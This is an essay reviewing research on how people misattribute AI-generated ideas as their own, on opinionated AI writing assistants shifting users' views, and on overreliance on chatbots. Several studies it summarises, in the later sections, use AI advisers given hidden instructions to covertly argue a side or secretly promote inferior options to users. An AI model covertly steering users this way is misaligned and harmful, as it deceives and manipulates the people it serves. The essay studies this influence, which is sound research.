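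Otto might do worse than these students, because he would read his notes weeks later rather than after half a minute. He might also do better, because a false note could conflict with something he knows, as a diary entry about lunch with a friend would if the friend had moved to Australia, while an extra word in a random list conflicts with nothing. The students had also used the file for only four lists, and nobody asked them whether it felt like part of them. The experiments show that people trust their own records, but not that a feeling of ownership is the reason.

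### Learning that the file can change

A follow-up by Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021), *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, helps explain why. They first repeated the task with 32 students. After the fourth list, they told the students about the extra word, then added another to the fifth. Acceptance of the added word fell from 94% to 72%.

They then ran two larger online experiments, each with 160 people. Participants were asked to type only the words they thought they had seen, so their answers were meant to reflect what they believed they had seen, not just what was in the file. In one experiment, half the participants learnt about the tampering after the fourth list. In the other, half expected to lose access to their file before the fourth memory test, though everybody got it back.

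The table compares the extra word with the genuine word just before it. The last two columns show sensitivity and leniency, calculated from the pooled results. A word counts as flagged if the participant left it out.

| | Included the extra word | Included the genuine word | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not told about earlier tampering | 58% | 88% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Told about earlier tampering | 41% | 90% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
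| Expected to keep the file | 66% | 94% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Expected to lose the file | 44% | 91% | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Pereira and colleagues conclude that both measures made people better at spotting the extra word without making them more suspicious of everything in the file. The figures mostly support this. Sensitivity rose in both experiments, but people who expected to lose the file also became less lenient. The estimates are rough because each participant contributed only one extra word and one genuine word to each comparison.

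People who expect to lose their notes have to learn the words, so an unfamiliar word is more likely to seem wrong to them. (They may also have become suspicious when the file unexpectedly reappeared.) People who know about the tampering might also put more effort into learning the next list. If this difference in learning is the explanation, the students in the original experiments missed the extra word largely because they had relied on the file instead of their memory. People can rely on a tool this way without feeling that it is part of themselves, just as they might rely on a colleague's minutes.

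After learning about the tampering, 41% still included the extra word. In the experiment on tampering, people who left out the extra word on the fourth list had included only 80% of the genuine words on the first three lists, while everyone else had included 93%. Those who left it out seem to have been stricter all along, and they omitted more genuine words as a result.

### How people work out where a thought came from

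Psychologists use the term *source monitoring* for working out where a memory or idea came from, such as oneself, another person or a device. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading theory, that people judge a memory's source from its qualities. These include what they saw or heard, where and when it happened, how they felt, and any mental effort they remember making.

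Suppose a woman remembers a plan to move the team meeting to Thursday. She will credit a colleague if she remembers the colleague's voice in the corridor, or herself if she remembers comparing everyone's calendars. If she remembers neither, she may go by how familiar the plan seems or how easily it comes to mind. This could lead her to credit herself with an AI system's suggestions, because they are fluent and people can mistake fluency for a sign that they produced something themselves.

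A person can misremember where an idea came from in two ways. She might forget the source and know only that somebody suggested the idea, or she might feel that it was her own. If she has only forgotten the source and has to guess, she will sometimes claim other people's ideas and sometimes credit others with hers. To show that people take a device's ideas for their own, researchers need to find that people claim the device's ideas more often than they credit the device with theirs.

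The word-list experiments support only the claim that people lose track of where information came from. Students who misremembered the extra word confused something they had read in a file with something they had heard through loudspeakers, and neither was their own thought. Earlier work that Zindulka and colleagues cite comes closer to showing that people mistake supplied ideas for their own. In one experiment, people alternated between solving word puzzles themselves and copying material from the experimenter, and later misattributed a large share of it. In studies of brainstorming, people have unknowingly claimed one another's ideas.

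### A chatbot's ideas, one week later

Zindulka and colleagues tested this with AI in 184 adults in Britain and the United States, most of whom used AI tools at least several times a week. In the first session, each person worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and entered five ideas for each, in a few keywords. They took the ideas from a chatbot for half of the problems and thought of their own for the other half. They then produced a sentence about each of the 40 ideas, again using the chatbot half the time.

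About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each one they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI, and how sure they were. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would test their memory.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
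|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92% | 92% |
| AI | Person | 38% | 79% |
| Person | AI | 64% | 80% |
| AI | AI | 79% | 89% |

When people had written their own sentence about the chatbot's idea, they claimed the idea as theirs about 62% of the time, more often than the 50% expected from guessing. They also made the opposite mistake, crediting the chatbot with their own idea 36% of the time when it had written the sentence.

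One explanation is that people often inferred who came up with an idea from who had written the sentence. The sentence was the only part of their work they could see, and more than half of them mentioned using clues such as tone, grammar or length. This would explain why they did fairly well when the idea and the sentence had the same source. It would also mean that rewriting an AI system's suggestion in your own words, as careful users often do, makes it harder to remember later that the suggestion came from AI.

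To separate memory from guessing, Zindulka and colleagues fitted a statistical model. Let s be the chance that someone who recognises an item remembers its source, and let β be the chance that she guesses "AI" when she doesn't. For an item she recognises:

chance of claiming the AI's contribution = (1 − s) × (1 − β)

chance of crediting the AI with her own = (1 − s) × β

For ideas, the model's estimates were 0.39 for s and 0.43 for β, which implies that people would claim about 35% of the chatbot's ideas as their own and credit the chatbot with about 26% of theirs. For sentences, s was 0.62 and β was 0.60, which gives 15% and 23%. So people lost track of the source of both, but their mistakes tended to favour themselves for ideas and the chatbot for sentences. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that an idea feels like a thought and leaves few details to remember, while a smooth sentence looks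 like something a chatbot would write. These estimates average over all four ways of working, so they don't show the large differences in the table.

The questions had no "don't know" option, so some answers may have been guesses rather than a real sense of where an idea or sentence came from. But people's confidence suggests that many weren't just guessing. When they had written their own sentence about the chatbot's idea, their confidence about the idea's source averaged 80 out of 100, and it was no higher when they were right than when they were wrong. At the end, they overestimated their overall accuracy by about 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

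This is one of the few experiments so far to test an AI assistant that resembles what people use. But in the parts that used the chatbot, people could paste its text and delete from it, but couldn't type. In ordinary work they would mix their own words with the chatbot's in the same sentence, which would probably make the sources harder to tell apart.

The experiment did not test scrutiny, because nobody asked participants whether the ideas were good. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that someone who mistakes AI text for her own might trust a document more than she should, or might find an error in it and think less of her own expertise. Logan and Crump's typists similarly accepted the blame for errors the computer had inserted.

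### Answers from the internet

People were mistaking information from the internet for their own knowledge before chatbots became common. Ward (2021), in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, reports eight experiments with 1,917 people and concludes that those who use Google to find information fail to accurately distinguish what they know from what they have looked up.

PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* describes one of the experiments, in which people answered 50 questions, then saw them again mixed with 20 new ones and had to say whether they had answered each from their own knowledge or by using the internet. Those who had used Google were less accurate than those who had used Wikipedia, and more likely to credit their own memory with information they had found online. Ward concluded that a seamless connection can lead people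 to believe that online information was "found within their own skulls".

Here people mistakenly tend to credit themselves rather than the device, and the size of this bias depends on the interface. This is the most direct evidence in this group that people take a device's contribution for their own. It is weaker evidence that Google *felt* like part of them. Wikipedia users usually have to open an article and look for the answer, which gives them more to remember about where they found it. Source monitoring theory would therefore predict Ward's result even if both websites felt equally separate from their users.

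If that is the explanation, AI systems could make the confusion worse. Zindulka and colleagues have not tested this, but they expect people to have more trouble remembering whether they searched for something when an AI system does the searching, because people no longer go from page to page and the answer appears directly in the chat.

Ward's question about where an answer came from is different from the question of how much people think they know. *Searching Online May Make You Think You're Smarter Than You Are* (Rutsch, 2015) reports on research by Matthew Fisher, who thinks people treat online knowledge as their own because finding it takes so little effort. In his view, people who look up an answer immediately never have to face their ignorance and ask for help, and they don't discover how poor their explanations are until they run into the gaps. But someone can remember that she looked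 up how a fridge works and still overrate her understanding. This overconfidence fits the claim that people take the internet's knowledge for their own, but doesn't establish it.

There is also nothing wrong with saying "I know that" about something one looked up yesterday and still remembers. But forgetting the source becomes a problem if it turns out to be unreliable. Suppose a man learns that a chatbot has been giving wrong doses for a common painkiller. He now has reason to doubt anything it told him about painkillers, but he can apply that doubt only if he remembers which of his beliefs came from the chatbot. Forgetting where he read the dose prevents this just as much as thinking he has always known it.

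### Signing the postcard

People can also know where a text came from, feel that it isn't theirs, and put their name on it anyway. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to produce four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and upload them to a website. Each person wrote one postcard alone, made another by changing up to 30 words of a draft by the language model GPT-3, chose one from three that GPT-3 had written, and accepted one GPT-3 postcard unchanged.

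Afterwards, participants marked who each text should belong to on a scale from "me" to "AI". They placed all three kinds of AI postcard much closer to "AI" than the postcard they had written themselves. But when they filled in the author's name on the website, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI for each kind of AI postcard, and most gave just their own name.

This shows that people can declare themselves the author of a text without feeling that they are. It supports neither of the claims about memory, because participants knew where the text came from and didn't feel that it was their own. A researcher who counted names on the website would have wrongly concluded that most people regarded the AI's text as theirs. Signing a postcard is also a convention, and a traveller who copies a line from a guidebook onto a card still signs it. In a second study with 96 people, Draxler and colleagues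 compared AI with a supposedly human ghostwriter. The gap between felt and declared authorship was larger with the supposed human, so people don't withhold credit only from machines.

The first study also tested whether people feel more ownership of AI text that imitates their own writing. Half of the participants received postcards from a version of GPT-3 trained on their writing. The others were told that their version was personalised, but it wasn't. The personalised postcards resembled people's own writing somewhat more, but the two groups didn't differ in how much they felt the texts were theirs. With 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Participants tended to feel more ownership of a postcard when they felt they had controlled what it said.

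Of the 30 participants, 17 thought that people should not have to label text they had produced with AI. One of them saw no problem with unlabelled AI text if the user checked it before sending it. That person disowned the writing but accepted the job of checking it, roughly as an editor does. If people can do this in practice, they can scrutinise a text and take responsibility for it whether or not it feels like their own. Draxler and colleagues put no errors in the postcards for participants to catch.

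## Is influence stronger when it seems to be one's own thought?

One participant in Draxler's postcard experiment said the AI's text was not theirs but was willing to check it, as an editor checks someone else's copy. Writers need editors partly because they are too lenient with their own work. If people are equally lenient with their own reasoning, they might resist an AI's suggestions less when these feel like their own thoughts than when they come from a separate adviser.

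### Judging the same argument twice

To find out whether people go easier on their own reasoning, researchers need them to judge the same argument twice, once as their own and once as somebody else's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, managed this with a trick. They used short logic problems. One of this kind might say that a shop sells pears and none of the pears are ripe, then ask what follows about the shop's fruit. (Some of it isn't ripe. The rest may be.)

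1. In the first experiment, 237 people in the United States solved five problems, choosing one of five answers to each and writing down their reasons.
2. They then saw the problems again. Each came with a reminder of their own answer, plus a different answer and argument that supposedly came from another participant. They could change their minds.
3. On the fourth problem the reminder was false. It credited them with an answer they hadn't given, and the "other participant's" answer and argument were the ones they had written a few minutes earlier.

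When the researchers later described the swap, 53% of people said they had noticed it, though only about a third of them could say which problem it affected. Among those who hadn't noticed, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected it more often when it supported a wrong answer (66%) than a right one (41%).

A second experiment, with 174 people, added a stage at the start. People first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change the answer while writing. This time 46% said they had noticed the swap. The table shows how the 86 people in the main analysis, who hadn't noticed, treated the crucial problem. An answer counts as flagged if the person gave it up or rejected the argument for it. The last two columns are calculated from the pooled results.

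| | Flagged when wrong | Flagged when right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing for their own first answer | 20% | 24% | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Judging their own argument as someone else's | 69% | 43% | 0.7 | −0.2 |

People defending their own answers kept most of them and were no more likely to drop wrong answers than right ones. They were much less lenient, and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, when they thought the argument was someone else's.

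Some of the gain in sensitivity may come from the design. In the final stage, people saw two answers, one of which was always right, whereas earlier they had no such hint. Someone who can recognise a right answer would look more discerning at this stage even if she had barely read the argument. The analysis also kept only the people who missed the trick, and Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that those who spotted it tended to be better at the logic problems. A sceptic could say that the rest just weren't paying much attention.

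Of the people who had been right the first time but missed the swap, about four in ten rejected their own correct argument and stuck with a wrong answer that they had never given but believed was theirs.

That looks like favouritism towards arguments that seem to be one's own, but agreement could also explain it. Trouche and colleagues note that people examine any argument superficially, even someone else's, when they already accept its conclusion. In the experiment, the argument that seemed to be someone else's also contradicted the answer people thought they had given, so the two explanations can't be separated. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe a related experiment in which people read equally strong arguments from sources they either highly trusted or highly distrusted, and the source did not seem to affect how they judged the arguments. If agreement makes people careless, users will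 apply little scrutiny to a chatbot that shares their opinions, however separate from them it feels.

### Opinions people never held

Trouche and colleagues borrowed their swap from the *choice blindness* method, in which researchers lead people to believe that they chose something they didn't. They summarise a 2012 experiment by Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg in which people rated how far they agreed with moral statements, such as that an action that might harm the innocent is morally reprehensible. The researchers then used sleight of hand to reverse some of the statements, so that someone who had agreed with this one now appeared to have agreed that such an action is permissible. When the researchers asked people to defend their answers, more than half often missed the reversal and gave coherent, detailed arguments for the opposite of what they had originally said.

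The same group has found choice blindness about faces, jam, tea and political choices, and other researchers have found it in financial decisions. Of the evidence in this section, the moral survey comes closest to planting an opinion that people take for their own. But people may find it awkward to disown their own questionnaire, and some probably had no firm view. Someone who has campaigned against the death penalty for twenty years would presumably notice if a form recorded her as supporting it.

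Research on advice points the same way. Psychologists often measure how much people use advice like this:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a woman guesses that her suitcase weighs 10 kilograms, her brother says 14, and she settles on 11. She moved a quarter of the way toward his guess, so the weight of his advice is 1/4. If she had given both guesses equal weight, it would have been 1/2. People typically give their own opinion more weight than an adviser's, which psychologists call *advice discounting*.

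People also discount advice from AI. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether 12 faces were more sad or more happy overall, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about 33% of the time. If they had considered the AI as reliable as themselves, the figure would probably have been nearer half. Discounting advice is often reasonable, since people know their own reasons better than an adviser's. But it gave these participants only limited protection. The AI was biased, and the researchers report that working with it increased people's own bias.

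These experiments suggest that an AI would have more influence if its contributions seemed to be the user's own. The user would examine its arguments less closely, defend its opinions as hers, and give its judgements the weight she normally gives her first impression. But only the experiment with faces involved AI. In Trouche's and Hall's experiments, the researchers also had to deceive people about which answers were their own, and an AI would have to cause a similar mistake in ordinary use.

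### Finishing someone else's sentence

The philosophers Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, describe how someone else's suggestion could come to seem like one's own thought. In their example, someone at a conference says she finds the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze inspiring, but can't find the word for what she dislikes about his writing. A colleague suggests "abstruse". She agrees that his writing is too abstruse and carries on. She already held the opinion, and she made the word her own by accepting it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think AI systems will increasingly play the colleague's part.

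They call this *midtended* cognition, because it falls between an intention, which a person forms from within, and an extension of the mind such as Otto's notebook. The AI completes something the user has only begun to mean, and they count its intervention as part of her intentional act. The key feature is how finely the two contributions interlock. People in a conversation exchange complete remarks, and processes inside the brain interact far below what a person could notice, while midtended cognition happens between these levels, in the middle of a sentence or a drawing. They think it resembles thinking with another person more than using a notebook, though it isn't quite either.

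When a user stops noticing the hammer or pencil she is using, the result is still her doing, because the tool has no aims and only responds to hers. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo contrast this with a smart tennis racket that adjusts the player's movements to improve her shots. She may feel completely absorbed in the game while the racket anticipates and alters what she does, on a scale she isn't fully aware of. On their account, then, her sense of effortless play is poor evidence that the play is all hers.

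In the conference example, the speaker knows that the word came from her colleague, so an idea can become hers without any failure of source monitoring. She can also check the word against a definite opinion, and would have rejected "cheerful". If she had barely read Deleuze and had started the sentence only to be sociable, "abstruse", "political" and "repetitive" would all fit, and whichever she heard first might become her opinion. Midtended cognition seems most open to manipulation when the user's intention is vague enough for several completions to fit it.

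### Writing with an opinionated assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested something close to this. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to an online post with at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue the text whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. They could accept the suggestions word by word. For half of these people, the model had hidden instructions to argue that social media was good, and for the other half, that it was bad. The researchers repeated the instruction just before each writer's latest sentence, because otherwise the model tended to follow the writer's opinion.

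The biased assistants changed what people wrote. Independent judges scored each sentence from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (good), and each biased assistant moved the average score by about 0.29 toward its bias. Laziness explains only part of the effect, which was larger among people who finished in under 160 seconds but still 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant.

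The assistant also affected what people said they believed. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. A shift of 0.2 would move someone from the median opinion to about the 58th percentile.

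Few people noticed the slant. Among people whose own opinion matched the assistant's side, 10% thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose opinion didn't. This fits Trouche's point about agreement. Only about a third of those who agreed with the assistant, and a fifth of those who didn't, thought it had influenced their argument. The researchers asked about people's earlier opinions only at the end, when the assistant had already affected their answers to that question a little.

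The comparison group had no assistant, so the experiment can't separate the effect of biased suggestions from the effect of having any suggestions. But an assistant that only helped people write more fluently shouldn't have pushed the two assisted groups in opposite directions.

A team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman published a larger version in March 2026, with 2,582 participants according to Asia Business Daily's *When Using AI Writing Tools, User Attitudes Tend to Align*. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants wrote essays on standardised tests in education, the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Someone who began "In my view" might see a suggestion that the death penalty should be illegal because the American constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. On a scale from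 1 to 5, people with the biased assistant were almost half a point closer to its position afterwards than people without it. About three-quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that the team told some people before they wrote that the AI would be biased, and told others afterwards that it had been. Naaman said that "nothing helped" and that attitudes still shifted.

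### Does ownership explain the shift?

In AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), Naaman says that writing with such an assistant doesn't feel like being persuaded, and compares it to "expressing my own thoughts with some aid". *Reactive Writers* (2026), a paper on how people write with AI suggestions, describes how this could happen. The interface draws writers' attention to a suggestion just when they are looking for an idea. When they adapt the suggestion, they embed the AI's framing in their own tone, experiences and reasoning. The paper doesn't claim to establish cause and effect.

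Jakesch and colleagues consider a more specific mechanism that psychologists call *self-perception*. People without a firm opinion may work out what they think from what they have just said or done. Someone who has written three sentences praising social media, for example, may conclude that they like it. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new arguments fully explain their results, because people's writing leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, rather than shifting gradually as the arguments built up.

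Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that in the newer experiments, suggestions that appeared while people were writing shifted their attitudes more than arguments written in advance did. The article attributes this to people having effectively written the biased views themselves.

But this explanation doesn't easily account for the study's finding that people who accepted none of the suggestions also moved towards the AI's position. They might have absorbed an idea and written it in their own words, or the suggestions might have influenced what they thought about. Someone who reads a suggestion about the constitution each time she pauses will probably think less about deterrence, regardless of where she believes the suggestion came from.

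Live suggestions can also persuade more than prepared text without seeming to be the user's own thoughts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared AI conversations with fixed messages written by AI and found that the conversations were 41% more persuasive with one model and 52% more with another. The AI is plainly another speaker in a conversation, so interaction alone may explain much of the advantage of live suggestions. But Argyle et al. (2025) found little evidence that getting people to think an issue through with an AI persuaded them much more than a single generic message.

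The failure of warnings is better evidence for ownership, though not conclusive, because warnings would fail if people couldn't guard against an influence that feels like their own thinking. Warnings can work against a chatbot. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people were harder to persuade when they saw ChatGPT as biased, but that experiment was about bias against their own political party, which gave them a reason to treat the chatbot as an opponent. Merely knowing that a text comes from AI seems to do little, even when nobody could mistake the text for their own thought. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labeling policy messages as AI-generated made no difference to how persuasive they were.

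People may also adopt a view first and come to feel that it is theirs afterwards. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, had 50 experts analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. At four points in the analysis there were two defensible options, and a coin toss the experts didn't know about decided which one the agent would favour. The experts went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

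Afterwards, more than half of them rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, yet 77% repeated the agent's talking points when they justified their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. Nothing about the agent made it seem like part of themselves while they worked. It argued openly for an option and they agreed, perhaps because it persuaded them or because agreeing was easier, and the sense of ownership may have come later. They hadn't accepted errors, since both options were defensible, but they had lost the independence from the agent that makes a second opinion worth having.

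### Eight weeks of hidden argument

If influence works best when people don't recognise it, a chatbot that hides its purpose should persuade them more than one that argues openly. People do dislike open attempts to persuade them. In surveys for *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in the United States and Britain saw political outreach that aimed to persuade as less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom than outreach that did not.

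Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much this matters for opinions. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks:

- One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- Another used the same chatbot without any such change.
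- The third used the unchanged chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that ordinary persuasion experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument.

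This is strong evidence against the idea that hidden influence must be stronger than open influence because people are less wary of it. The study is also more realistic than the writing experiments in one important way, because people used the chatbot for their own purposes over two months and nobody made them discuss the policy.

The difference may largely reflect how much argument people encountered. Everyone in the third group was supposed to have a whole conversation about the policy, while most people probably don't ask a chatbot about any particular economic policy very often. Suppose a covert discussion, when it happened, was exactly as persuasive as an open one. The average effect across the whole group would then be

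average shift = share of people who had the discussion × 0.36

and to get 0.034, that share would have to be about 9%, or one person in eleven. So the result is compatible with covert arguments that are weak, and also with covert arguments that are strong but rare. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, holds that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once one has it.

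Another recent experiment suggests that covert steering can be powerful when users bring up the topic themselves. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult AI advisers about decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Some advisers secretly aimed to promote an inferior option, and they increased the share of people who preferred it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 87% of people called one kind of these advisers helpful, and 79% said the same of the other kind, which also used established influence tactics.

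It helps to set these experiments side by side, because an AI can hide its aim without hiding that it is the one speaking.

| | Where the AI's words appeared | What people knew of its aim | Shift towards the AI's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | In their own draft | Nothing | About 0.2 standard deviations |
| Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues | In their own draft | Nothing, or a warning about bias | Almost half a point on a 5-point scale |
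| Velez and colleagues, covert | In a chat | Nothing | 0.034 standard deviations |
| Velez and colleagues, open | In a chat | That it wanted to persuade them | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Sabour and colleagues | In a consultation | Nothing | Up to 38 percentage points |

The covert chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment had a hidden goal, but users still saw its arguments in a chat window as someone else's remarks, which they could accept or dispute. They could judge those arguments as strictly as Trouche found people judge other people's arguments. The experiment therefore doesn't test an AI that feels like part of oneself, and an assistant that completed people's sentences for eight weeks might influence them more or less than this chatbot did.

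It does give a reason to expect smaller effects from writing assistants in ordinary use than in the experiment. Jakesch's participants had to write about social media, the assistant interrupted whenever they paused, and they answered the survey a few minutes later. If only one user in eleven ever wrote about a topic on which her assistant was biased, a shift of 0.2 among those who did would average about 0.02 across all users, less than the covert chatbot's effect. On the other hand, a bias in a widely used assistant could extend to many topics, and small average shifts can matter in close elections. One percent of two million voters is 20,000 people, the number Naaman says would be enough in Pennsylvania to flip an election.

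The success of open persuasion may not conflict with Trouche's results. When arguments seemed to come from others, his participants rejected bad ones more often than good ones, so a well-supported case from an obvious outsider should persuade people. Simon reports that AI models persuade people mainly by giving them more facts, and describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Somebody who changes her mind after such a conversation may have scrutinised every word, so a large shift in opinion is not in itself a sign of poor scrutiny. A self-like interface would probably give the greatest advantage to weak arguments, which people would reject if they came from anyone else.

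None of these experiments measured whether people scrutinize an argument less when it feels like their own. Researchers could test this by giving people a mix of sound and flawed arguments on the same topic. Half the participants would see the arguments as remarks in a chat, and the other half would see them as completions of their own sentences. Both groups would read the same amount, rate how much each argument felt like their own, and mark the ones they thought were flawed. If the second group missed more of the flawed arguments, mainly when the arguments felt like their own, that feeling of ownership would be the likely cause.

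## Is weak checking of AI caused by its feeling like oneself?

People often accept wrong answers from AI systems that don't feel like part of them. Psychologists noticed something similar decades ago in people who worked with autopilots and computerised warnings. They called it *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without adequate checking. People can follow a warning without mistaking it for their own thought. If they fail to check AI for similarly ordinary reasons, making it feel like part of them might make little difference.

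### Following a chatbot that is wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, used seven problems that each tempt people towards a particular wrong answer. In a problem of this kind, a notebook and a pen might cost £11 together, with the notebook costing £10 more than the pen. Many people say the pen costs £1, but it costs 50p.

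In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot on each problem. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half of the problems. They followed it 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong.

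Participants who worked alone solved 46% of the problems. Those with the chatbot solved 71% when it was instructed to answer correctly and 32% when it was instructed to answer incorrectly. Overall, the chatbot users were more confident in their answers, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those who worked alone.

In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learnt after each problem whether they had got it right. The table covers the problems on which people consulted the chatbot. Its last two columns give sensitivity and leniency, calculated from the pooled results.

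| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20% | 7% | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 20% | 12% | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 42% | 8% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Payment and feedback mostly made people better at telling wrong answers from right ones, rather than more suspicious of every answer. People apparently had some ability to do this that they weren't using, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Because the same people received both payment and feedback, we can't tell from the experiment which one helped.

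Shaw and Nave write that people who surrender to AI adopt its judgment as their own. But their theory places AI outside the self, and they measured accuracy, chatbot use and confidence, not whether the chatbot's answers felt like people's own thoughts.

People know that chatbots make mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Only 11% found AI results very trustworthy, and about three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time. These findings are compatible with Shaw and Nave's results, since someone can check some of the time and still miss most errors.

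### Ordinary reasons for not checking

One reason people don't check AI carefully is that checking takes effort. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a model in which people weigh the benefit of using an AI's suggestion when a task takes a lot of mental effort. The model fits the results of Shaw and Nave's third experiment, because payment makes a correct answer worth more.

But saving effort can't be the whole explanation. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants faced hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The AI advice was almost always wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, while those who could ask for advice declined only 6% of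 the time. Declining was about the easiest option, but people asked the AI instead.

In the third experiment, access to AI cut the share of questions people got right from 28% to 10%, while their confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. When people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they asked for advice slightly less often, and those with AI got 17% right. In the last experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, and the share of questions people declined fell from 35% to 1% when no money was at stake. Some people may have assumed that the researchers wanted them to use the advice, but that wouldn't explain why they became so much more confident.

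People may also defer to AI as an authority. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), Klingbeil and colleagues found that just knowing advice came from an AI could make people rely on it too much in risky decisions, even when the advice conflicted with other information or their own interests. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers.

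In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people followed advice from AI 83% of the time and advice from humans 65% of the time. But the human advisers were other participants, so people may have followed the AI more often because it argued better.

Another of Jones's experiments shows how much argument matters. In it, 420 psychology undergraduates answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then received advice on five of them. On the last of the five, the AI always contradicted an answer that the student had got right and was, on average, 95% confident about. Some students discussed the question with the AI for up to five minutes. Others saw only a message in which "The LLM Assistant" gave the supposedly correct answer, with no reasons. The AI changed the answers of 42% of those who talked with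 it and 17% of those who saw only the message.

Labeling an adviser as AI has some influence, but a fluent argument has much more. Wording can also reduce reliance. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes research in which people were less likely to accept wrong AI answers that began with something like "I'm not sure, but", though the effect depended on the phrasing.

Finally, people may stop checking an AI because it has usually been right. Jones and colleagues tested this by having the AI argue for the right answer on all of the first four questions or on none. Half of the students were told the correct answer after each question. The table shows how often the AI then talked students out of a correct answer to the fifth question.

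| | AI right on the first four | AI wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, students learnt the answers | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, students didn't | 38% | 48% |
| Bare message, students learnt the answers | 25% | 6% |
| Bare message, students didn't | 19% | 16% |

The AI's record made a large difference when students could see it, but no statistically significant difference when they couldn't (38% versus 48%). A good record can therefore explain why people trust a navigation app that keeps getting them home, but it explains less well why they trust a chatbot whose answers they never check. In two earlier experiments, students relied heavily on the AI from the first question. They may have already trusted it after years of using chatbots.

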